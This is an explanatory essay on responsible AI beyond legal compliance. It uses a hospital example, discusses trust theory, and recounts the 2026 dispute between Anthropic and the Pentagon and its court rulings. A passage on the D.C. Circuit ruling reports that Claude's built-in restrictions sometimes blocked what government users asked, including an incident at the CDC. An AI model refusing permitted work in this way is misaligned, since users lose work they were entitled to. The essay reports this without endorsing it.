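# Responsible AI beyond legal compliance, and how trustworthiness can be demonstrated

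## What responsible, lawful and trustworthy mean

Responsible AI is AI whose makers and users meet their obligations to the people it affects, whether or not the law requires it. The subject covers both what those obligations are and how an organisation can show outsiders that it has met them.

"Responsible AI" has no settled meaning. *Responsible Engineering*, a chapter in a textbook on building products with machine learning, lists the differing principles of Microsoft, Google, the European Union and the White House, and notes that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch had catalogued 173 sets of ethics guidelines by about 2023. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) uses a definition focused on conduct, taken from an earlier paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. Under this definition, responsible developers work to keep the risk of harm to users and society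 acceptably low and, ideally, to make social benefit more likely. They test for safety and security during development and study the likely social impact before release. They are also willing to delay a release, or to abandon a project that cannot meet a high safety standard.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) defines a responsible system more narrowly, as one that ensures auditability and accountability throughout its design, development and use, according to its specifications and the regulation of the field in which it operates. It is easier to check whether a system meets this definition, but the definition ties responsibility closely to existing regulation. The wider definition leaves room for duties that regulators have not thought of yet.

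An invented example makes these terms easier to follow. A hospital group receives 10,000 messages a day from patients about prescriptions, test results, symptoms and appointments. It wants a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text) to draft the replies, and an outside company supplies the model. The hospital group's doctors and nurses read each draft, then send, edit or discard it. If one draft in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong dose, the staff would have to catch ten of them a day among 9,990 drafts that look much the same.

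### Lawful, ethical and robust

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Commission set up, list three requirements for trustworthy AI. Such AI should be lawful, meaning that it respects all applicable laws and regulations; ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social environment.

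A system can meet any one of these standards and fail another. *Responsible Engineering* illustrates the gap between lawful and ethical with the case of Martin Shkreli, a pharmaceutical executive who bought the licence to produce Daraprim, a 60-year-old drug, and raised its price from $13 to $750 a pill. This was legal, but the public largely thought it wrong. The hospital could create a similar gap without changing the software. Reading 10,000 drafts a day takes about 167 hours of staff time at one minute each and about 28 hours at ten seconds each. A manager who set the ten-second target might break no law but would make the human check a formality.

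Robustness is a separate matter because a conscientious developer whose lawyers have found no problems can still release a model that misreads the abbreviations doctors use for doses. Social robustness matters as much as technical robustness. A model that does well in the developer's tests may do badly in a hospital ward where tired staff approve its drafts at the end of a shift.

The expert group spelled the idea out in seven requirements:

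- human control, so that people oversee the system and can make informed decisions
- safety and security, with a fallback plan for failures
- protection of privacy and sound management of data
- openness about the data, the system and its limits
- fairness, including access for people with disabilities
- benefit to society and care for the environment
- clear responsibility for outcomes, with redress when things go wrong

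Some of these requirements are much easier to demonstrate than others. The hospital can measure how often drafts contain errors, but it could hardly prove that its drafting tool benefits "all human beings, including future generations", which is also on the European Commission's list. In July 2020 the group added a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which developers and deployers can use to assess themselves. Because these are self-assessments, outsiders still have to decide whether to believe the results.

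### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of relying on someone, and trustworthiness is what makes that reliance warranted. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate dwells on trust and neglects trustworthiness, although each can exist without the other. Savers and professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who stole their money. Some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children unprotected against measles because they wrongly believed the vaccine was more dangerous.

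If trust can be wrongly given or wrongly refused, increasing it is a poor goal. O'Neill said in a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Opinion polls are of limited use here. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. These figures describe attitudes to whole professions, so they don't help a patient decide whether to believe a particular doctor. Similarly, a survey showing that patients like the hospital's AI-drafted replies would be evidence of the patients' attitudes, but not of whether the replies were correct.

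O'Neill argues that people usually need to judge a particular claim or commitment, rather than whether an institution is trustworthy in general. To do so, they look for evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Such evidence is often available in daily life, but it is scarce when people deal with strangers, opaque institutions or specialist knowledge. Untrustworthy people also have good reason to hide their untrustworthiness. Complex societies therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as professional qualifications, registers of interests and audits.

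Indirect evidence must also be useful to the people who need it. O'Neill's example is the medical consent form, which patients sign but often cannot understand. The signature protects the doctor from liability but gives the patient no better grounds for trust. O'Neill also observed that polls had generally reported falling trust over the same decades in which institutions added more and more accountability procedures. She attributed this partly to real malpractice and partly to accountability systems whose output the public could not use. This is more a judgement than a finding, and O'Neill was astonished at how little systematic research there was on the question. It is still relevant to the hospital, because a 200-page technical file might satisfy a specialist without giving patients any better grounds for trust.

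Assurance means both justified confidence in a claim and the work of producing that confidence. CDEI, a UK government advisory body on data and AI, published a roadmap that presented assurance as a way to build "justified trust". The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes a later government roadmap, which describes assurance as providing ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". Both phrases share O'Neill's emphasis on whether trust is deserved. In the later roadmap, assurance is also intended to speed up the adoption of AI, a different aim that could conflict with refusing trust when it isn't deserved.

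### Whether software can be trustworthy

Several philosophers think "trustworthy AI" is a confused term. One of them, Thomas Metzinger, belonged to the expert group that wrote the European guidelines. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that he called the term conceptual nonsense and saw it as a means of ethics washing, the use of ethical language as a substitute for ethical conduct.

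Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, uses two cases to distinguish trust from reliance. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month relies on her to do so again next week. A man with a painful chronic illness relies on the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Both rely on someone, but only the patient trusts the person he relies on. Many philosophers attribute the difference to the doctor's goodwill towards the patient, and others to what the patient is entitled to expect of her. Software has no goodwill, and it makes no sense to blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis, for which people would hold the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital responsible. Hatherley concludes that an AI system can be reliable, as the sunrise is, but not trustworthy, so "reliable AI" would be the better name for the goal.

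Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion using three theories of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do something, whatever their motive. The affective account requires goodwill, and the normative account requires a commitment for which the trusted party can be held responsible. AI satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan regards as reliance rather than trust. The difference is that broken trust can be a betrayal, as when a friend gives away a secret, while a lift that is out of order only disappoints people. Ryan also worries that calling software trustworthy shifts responsibility away from its makers. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) similarly distinguishes an AI system, which may cause an outcome, from its developers, who are ethically responsible for it.

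Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, but the general-purpose models now on sale do not fit that description well. The premise about agency has held up better, since Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) still find in *Beyond the algorithm* that contemporary systems do not meet the minimal requirements of genuine agency.

Others think the objection conflicts with how people ordinarily use the word "trust", or that it matters little. *Trustworthy AI*, a set of replies to critics, notes that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's that has not passed a safety test in years. It argues that anyone whose theory implies these people are all mistaken must explain why. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, answers Hatherley with "so what", comparing the complaint that medical AI is not trustworthy to complaining that a vintage sports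 car does not love its owner back. Mainz argues that people mostly care whether the outputs are accurate and consistent, with due attention to bias.

Mainz has a point about what patients want from a reply to their message, but patients cannot check whether the model is accurate, and the hospital can check only in part. Beyond that, they have the developer's word that it tested the model on cases like theirs, reported the results accurately and left out nothing important. That word comes from people, who can lie, cut corners or keep a promise, so "trust" is the right term even on the strictest account. Ryan expressly allows for this, giving the example of eBay users, who rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company and its staff. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it.

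To explain what would justify believing a developer, Brundage and colleagues define trust as confidence in the reliability of another party's claims, based on evidence about those or related claims. On this definition, a trustworthy developer routinely supplies enough of that evidence. They compare this to air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technology, laws, norms and institutions that surround it, not because of its publicity about safety. The developer's claims must be verifiable, meaning that they could turn out false and that outsiders can test them with evidence. Trustworthiness also depends, in their view, on the developer's values, its dealings with affected communities and the recourse it offers to people it harms.

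Motives matter somewhat even to a buyer who cares only about results. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They may find him reliable but not trustworthy. A developer that tested carefully only where it risked a fine would be in the same position, and the hospital could rely on it only in those areas.

Song and colleagues include people in their definition. They jointly assess the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the legal and social institutions around it. Each must meet its own minimum, and they reject combining them into one weighted score, so an accurate model would not make up for a developer that concealed its failures. The software need only be reliable, provided that the people and institutions around it are trustworthy.

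### Who takes part, and who assesses

The developer makes the AI model or system, and the deployer uses it with real people. The hospital group in the example is the deployer. The trade body techUK observes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that most organisations buy AI rather than build it, so the developer and deployer are often different organisations. A regulator is a public authority that enforces the law on developers and deployers. An assessor examines the system, or the organisation behind it, and reports the findings.

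The people affected by the system usually have the least say. A patient may act on a wrong answer, or may find that a private message has been shared more widely than expected. Relatives whom patients mention in their messages also have their data at risk, and may never learn that the system exists. Nurses and doctors can also be harmed if they are blamed for a mistake that a tired reader was always likely to miss.

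The developer has to convince the hospital's managers and clinicians before they buy. The hospital has to satisfy its regulator and give patients an honest account they can follow. techUK also names investors, who now ask for assurance evidence before investing, and insurers, who consider it when deciding on cover. These audiences need different information. For example, an insurer may want failure rates, while a patient may want to know who read the reply before it went out.

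ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, classify assessments by who carries them out in their joint rules for drafting standards, according to a document on the website of ANSI, the American standards institute. The first party is the manufacturer or supplier, so the developer's own tests are first-party assessment. The second party is the user or purchaser. If the hospital tries the model on 500 old messages before signing the contract, that is second-party assessment. The third party is an independent body, such as an outside laboratory with no stake in the sale.

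The labels depend on what is being examined. Once the hospital runs its own reply service and checks how well it works, the hospital is a first party, because the service is its own product. Independence does not guarantee competence. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), reports that independent assessors struggle to find skilled people and to keep up with AI development.

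### The routes of demonstration

A developer or deployer can support its claims in five main ways, often in combination:

- Documentation: the developer publishes a description of the system, its tests, its risks and its safeguards, for instance in a system card that accompanies a model.
- Testing: someone runs the system on chosen cases and records how it behaves.
- Audit: an assessor compares a system or an organisation with stated claims or criteria and reports a conclusion.
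- Certification: an independent body gives written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements, in the definition of ISO, which issues no certificates itself.
- Technical proof: a specialist uses mathematics, cryptography or secure hardware to establish a precise property of the system, under stated assumptions.

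## Deciding whether obeying the law is enough

Before the hospital group can show that it has met its obligations, it has to work out what they are. The easiest answer is that it must obey the law. In *Responsible AI governance shouldn't start — much less end — at legal compliance*, Leong and Kumarasamy, two lawyers who advise companies on AI, report that clients have started asking why they need to do anything about a system that is not "high risk" under the EU's or Colorado's AI Act. They call this way of thinking narrow, unsafe for consumers and bad for business.

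The clients' question combines three issues. The first is whether an organisation can obey every law and still wrong people, which would mean that legality is not sufficient for responsibility. The second is whether legality is always necessary, since an organisation may have to break a law to avoid wronging people. If an organisation owes more than the law demands, the third issue is who decides how much more, whether its managers, a profession or the public.

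### Where the law falls short

Laws often take effect long after the harm begins. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude picture of her. He withdrew it within days, after journalists wrote about it, but imitators followed. The EU's ban on such "nudification" apps began to apply more than seven years later, on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

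Much of the conduct was already unlawful. A 2011 directive required EU countries to criminalise child sexual abuse images, including realistic artificial ones. A 2024 directive gives them until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent, where serious harm is likely. Data protection law also applied to the photographs, and in October 2025 Italy's regulator used it to block Clothoff, one of the best-known apps. The older rules mostly did not cover the app itself or, in many countries, a person who made a picture and showed it to nobody. Someone selling such an app in 2020 could have argued that only the customer had committed any crime. The seller would still have wronged the women in the pictures, and could have recognised this without a law against selling the app.

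Laws also leave gaps, which differ from place to place. Since January 2025, California has required hospitals and clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to say so in the message, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the text. A Californian hospital whose nurses approve drafts in ten seconds would arguably owe its patients no notice, and a hospital in a state without such a law might owe none whether or not anyone reviewed the drafts. Patients in both states have the same interest in knowing how closely anyone reviewed the message. *Responsible Engineering* says more generally that regulation usually affects only narrow aspects of software, often in particular fields and jurisdictions, and that software makers have long used their licences to disclaim liability for the rest.

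A law may protect few people if nobody enforces it. Clothoff's operator was registered in the British Virgin Islands, far from most of the people whose pictures its customers altered. A regulator with a small staff has to choose which cases to pursue, and an organisation can often guess that its own will not be among them.

Sometimes legal rules cause harm. The British Post Office accused its branch managers of theft and false accounting based on faulty figures from its accounting software, Horizon. *Responsible Engineering* reports that 540 postal workers were wrongly accused and convicted. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and the managers had little access to the records that would have exposed the faults. Parliament passed an act in 2024 to quash the convictions. A Post Office lawyer who checked only whether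 each prosecution followed the rules of evidence would have missed what was wrong with it.

### Duties over and above the law

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011, are the best-known statement that companies owe more than legal compliance. They list obeying all applicable laws and respecting human rights as separate requirements. Under Principle 11, reproduced with its commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 11*, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm in which they are involved. This responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws" and applies even when a government neglects its own duties.

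The UNGP Reporting Framework's *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* explains that obeying the law may not be enough because national laws may omit some internationally recognised rights, be weak, not apply to everyone or go unenforced. Where national laws fall below the international standard, companies should follow the international standard. According to the commentary that Shift, a nonprofit, publishes online, governments should consider a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures, so the Principles do not offer voluntary conduct as a replacement for law.

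The Principles also distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and having only a business link to it. If the hospital sends a patient the wrong dose, it causes the harm. If the developer knew that its model misread dose abbreviations and told no one, it contributed. Both would have to stop their part in the harm and help repair it, while an investor in the developer would have to use whatever influence it had. The scheme's weakness is that the Principles are not a treaty, and a patient cannot sue anyone for breaching them.

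Luciano Floridi's *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018) defines hard ethics as the moral reasoning people use to make new laws or challenge bad ones. In soft ethics, people use the same values to decide what an organisation should do beyond the existing rules, which they take as given. The hospital would be practising soft ethics if it told patients how its staff check the drafts, although no law requires it to. Floridi argues that soft ethics works only where the law is already broadly morally acceptable, as he thought the EU's data protection rules were.

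Soft ethics therefore has little to offer when the law requires companies to do wrong. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, asked American companies in South Africa to desegregate their workplaces, although apartheid law still required separate facilities. Companies that did so broke the law to meet a more basic obligation, and few people now think they should have obeyed, so acting responsibly does not always require obeying the law. The Guiding Principles are more cautious. According to the UNGP Reporting Framework, a company facing such a conflict should look for ways to honour the principles behind human rights standards while staying within national law.

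An AI company will rarely face such a stark choice, because it can usually turn down a contract or leave a market without breaking any law. There should also be a strong presumption in favour of obeying the law. A hospital manager who ignores a privacy law because he finds it foolish exposes patients to a risk they never agreed to.

### The case for stopping at the law

The most serious argument for stopping at the law is that elected legislatures, not companies, should decide what to permit. If a company forbids a use that the legislature has left lawful, a few executives overrule the legislature for everyone who depends on the product, and voters cannot remove them. These executives have more power when there are fewer competitors, so when only a handful of companies make the most capable models, their terms of use begin to work like legislation. Someone who applauds a company for refusing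 surveillance work would probably object if another company stopped its model from discussing lawful abortions, yet both companies would be exercising the same power.

This argument is strongest where a legislature has considered a question and deliberately left people free. Often it has made no such decision, as with nudification apps in 2019. Also, a law that permits an act does not require anyone to help with it, and a company that limits its own part in something overrules nobody as long as others can supply it. The argument does apply to a company that has no real competitors, or that changes its limits after customers have come to depend on the product. It is also a good reason to base additional duties on something broader than managers' opinions, as the Guiding Principles do by relying on rights that governments have already recognised.

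Milton Friedman made a related argument in a 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. A manager is the owners' employee, he wrote, and one who spends their money on social causes is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the tax, without being elected to do either. But he wanted managers to make money within society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", so his standard went beyond the law. He was also objecting to spending on general good causes, which differs from spending to avoid harming one's own customers, as a hospital does when it pays nurses to read drafts properly.

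Competition makes restraint expensive. A hospital that spends ten seconds checking each draft needs only a sixth of the staff time of one that spends a minute, so it could undercut the more careful hospital, whose restraint might then only change who does the harm. This is a good argument for binding rules that impose the same costs on everyone, such as the state laws that require large American developers to publish their safety frameworks, but a much weaker argument for doing the harm oneself until those rules exist. Buyers can also change the incentive, because developers that test carefully benefit if hospitals refuse to buy without seeing the tests.

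Ethics is also vague, so companies that disagree about what fairness requires can all sign up to "fairness". Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, which closely resembled those of medical ethics. He doubted that principles would work as well in AI as in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient loyalty. They have a long professional history and tested ways of turning principles into practice, and licensing bodies and courts can punish them. AI developers had much less of all this.

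The hospital example contains both sides of Mittelstadt's contrast. A nurse who approves a draft is still bound by the rules of her profession and could lose her licence. The engineers who built the model may belong to the ACM, a professional body for computing whose code of ethics includes a duty to avoid harm. But *Responsible Engineering* notes that such codes provide few means of enforcement. An organisation can remove vagueness to the extent that it can replace "we put patients first" with a duty specific enough that someone could fail to meet it.

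Critics who want more law distrust voluntary ethics because a company that publishes principles may persuade legislators to leave it alone, which is one form of ethics washing. *From ethics washing to ethics bashing* (Bietti, 2020) criticises companies for using ethical language in this way. It also criticises people who respond by dismissing moral reasoning altogether, because people need moral reasoning to judge the law as well. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's principles are sincere, but one useful sign is whether the company keeps to them when doing so loses it business, as one company did in 2026 at great cost.

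### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always excluded two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These terms caused little trouble at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With the terms in place, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and later awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

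In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum ordering an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Its section on what "Responsible AI" should mean is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

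Anthropic excluded autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It excluded surveillance because, it argued, AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person at a scale that legislators never considered.

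The first reason is easier for a company to defend, because a developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails, and tests could show whether the developer is right. Anthropic's view of surveillance law is a political judgement, on which an AI company has no special authority. But "all lawful uses" still requires judgement, because the customer's own lawyers decide what is lawful, and in classified work outsiders seldom learn what they decided.

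At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

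Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood in full, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. This fits the earlier objection that competitors can gain from a company's restraint, although the government also added a penalty far beyond the lost contract.

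Both sides appealed to democracy. Hegseth wrote that the Commander-in-Chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer weakens the charge that Anthropic had seized a veto, because stepping aside would have left the decision with the government.

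Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the government's case more carefully. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure how they can use it. This worry had some basis, since a senior official, Emil Michael, declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits.

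#### The ruling of 27 August

District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a hearing. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, the procurement statute Hegseth had cited. That definition concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and in her view Congress had aimed it at covert acts rather than at a supplier openly insisting on a contract term.

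The evidence on control favoured the company. Once the department had installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see how officials used it. The two limits existed only in the contract. By the end, the government relied on the claim that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Lin found no basis for this, and noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. If trustworthiness depends partly on honesty, a supplier that states its limits openly before signing has given its customer some evidence of trustworthiness.

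The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. This weakens the case for relying on "all lawful uses" alone. The department was asking Anthropic to trust it to obey the law, but its own lawyers later could not defend one of its first actions in the dispute.

#### The ruling of 25 September

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition of this risk requires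 no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had no way to switch off an installed model, but this did not reassure the majority, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the department could not keep using old versions forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court also cited occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it less alarming. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some requests, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

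On free speech, the two courts interpreted the events differently. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The majority thought the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that the department would not object to its advocacy. The majority also held that weighing the risks was a job for the President and the Secretary of War.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly objects that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into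 a possible means of coercing suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but a supplier of any political outlook could face such coercion.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, and her decision remained in effect after the appeal ruling, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), so only one of the two designations still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's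 Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

#### What the courts left open

Both courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier. Neither decided whether using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing would be wrong, or whether Anthropic had a duty to refuse to help. Neither held that a company must sell to the military on the military's terms, and Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but treated them as legally irrelevant. The August and September rulings are therefore not evidence of whether Anthropic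 acted ethically or whether its two limits were right.

While the September ruling stands, an American company that sells to the military can obey the law, state its limits honestly and still lose far more than the contract. A company may therefore decide to stay out of that market from the start, which would satisfy its own conscience but leave the work to companies with fewer scruples.

### A procedure for the hospital group

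The hospital group faces the same questions on a smaller scale, and it can work through them in four steps before it signs a contract with the developer.

1. List what the law requires in each place where the group operates. The list should cover data protection, discrimination, the professional duties of doctors and nurses, the rules on medical devices, any duty to tell patients about AI, and the conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act if the tool counts as high risk there. It should include laws that legislators have passed but that do not yet apply.
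2. List who could still be wronged if the hospital obeyed every one of those laws. It helps to go through people rather than principles: the patient who wrote, a relative named in the message, the nurse who reads the draft. Someone should ask these people directly, because managers are likely to miss some of the harms.
3. Decide what to add, and state each addition as a duty that someone could fail.
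4. Decide who must agree to each addition, and what happens if they refuse.

The third step takes staff time into account. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 daily messages concern drugs or symptoms, and that most of the ten dangerous drafts are among them. If nurses spend a minute on each of those drafts and ten seconds on each of the other 8,000, the work takes about 56 hours a day. That is twice as long as spending ten seconds on every draft, but a third of the time needed to spend a minute on every draft. The hospital would still have to find out whether a minute is long enough to catch a wrong dose.

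The fourth step has to include the developer. The hospital should ask which requests the model will refuse and whether a later version might refuse more, since a patient's question about an overdose could resemble requests the developer has chosen to block. The contract should name who can approve an exception, so that a night nurse does not have to call the developer for permission.

The results might look like this:

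| Who could still be wronged | What the law may leave open | What the hospital adds | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who receives a wrong dose | How long a nurse must spend on a draft | At least a minute for drafts about drugs or symptoms | Nurses, medical director, finance director |
| A patient who believes a doctor wrote the reply | Whether to mention AI after a nurse has reviewed the text | A notice on every reply that AI drafted | Patients' panel, medical director |
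| A relative named in a message | Whether the relative ever hears of the system | A ban on training the model with patients' messages, and a public notice about the system | Developer, data protection officer |
| A nurse who misses an error | How the hospital shares out blame | No disciplinary action if the nurse kept to the reading time | Staff representatives, hospital managers |

These people will not always agree. The finance director may object to 28 extra hours of work a day, and the patients' panel may think a minute is too short. The hospital's board then has to decide, because it is responsible for the service. It should record its reasons and the objections it overruled. If the people who would bear the risk still object, the board should reconsider whether to use the tool for those messages at all.

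## Deciding whether a system should be built or released

The hospital's board may still decide not to use the drafting tool. It should consider that option early, because if a system should not be built, even careful work on it is wasted at best.

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished two questions that engineers should ask. They validate a product by asking "Am I building the right product?" and verify it, in Boehm's narrow sense, by asking "Am I building the product right?" A team verifies a payroll program by comparing it with its written specification, and validates it by finding out whether it does what the payroll office needs. A program that matches its specification exactly can still be useless if whoever wrote the specification misunderstood those needs.

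Both questions get harder when "right" is a moral word. An engineer's right product satisfies the customer, but a landlord may be perfectly satisfied with software that turns away good tenants. Morally, the right system has an acceptable purpose and can achieve it. Building it in the right way means taking care and wronging nobody, whatever the specification happens to require. A system can meet one of these standards without the other:

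| | Careful work that wrongs nobody | Careless or wrongful work |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable purpose, which the system can achieve** | IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease and went through a trial with 900 patients before its sale in the US | Nest's smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, which a wave of the hand could switch off by accident |
| **Unacceptable purpose, or one the system cannot achieve** | The "mulching" system in a 2019 satire, which passes checks for fairness, accountability and transparency | DeepNude, the app for making fake nude pictures of women |

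The difference between the rows matters most when something goes wrong. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) attributes the danger of the Nest alarm, recalled in 2014, to a missing failsafe. Engineers can add a failsafe, but better engineering would only have made DeepNude's pictures more convincing.

### A monstrous system that passes its checks

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) describes an imaginary company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that grinds old people into food. Its software searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, picks out those who look over 60 in photographs, and sends drones to fetch them. The paper is written as if by researchers helping the company make this ethical, by which they mean fair, accountable and transparent.

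In the fairness test, the software selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender and a smaller share of every other group. The company adds data on 3,000 more people, and the software then selects between 41% and 57% of each group. The white men are in as much danger as before, so the company has made the rates more equal by killing more people in the other groups. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and relatives have 30 days to appeal. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision.

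The satire shows that a system can pass these checks and still be abominable. The checks are still needed, because a system with a good purpose can treat people unfairly. The company's plan would also have failed the European guidelines, which require AI to be lawful and to benefit society. The satire gives little help with purposes on which reasonable people differ, because everyone already agrees that killing people for food is wrong. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), satirizes work on aligning AI with many different people's values by offering a model that lets each society choose whom to mulch.

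Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, raises the same problem about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just if the journalists had found no such gap. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they might commit, and a bias test cannot settle whether that is acceptable.

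### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to do the first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project's history, which Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated together.

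The city took unusual care. It chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect, and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the effects on data protection and human rights. In it, the city also promises to train staff not to rely too much on the model, and says that three different employees would handle a flagged case before the city made a final decision.

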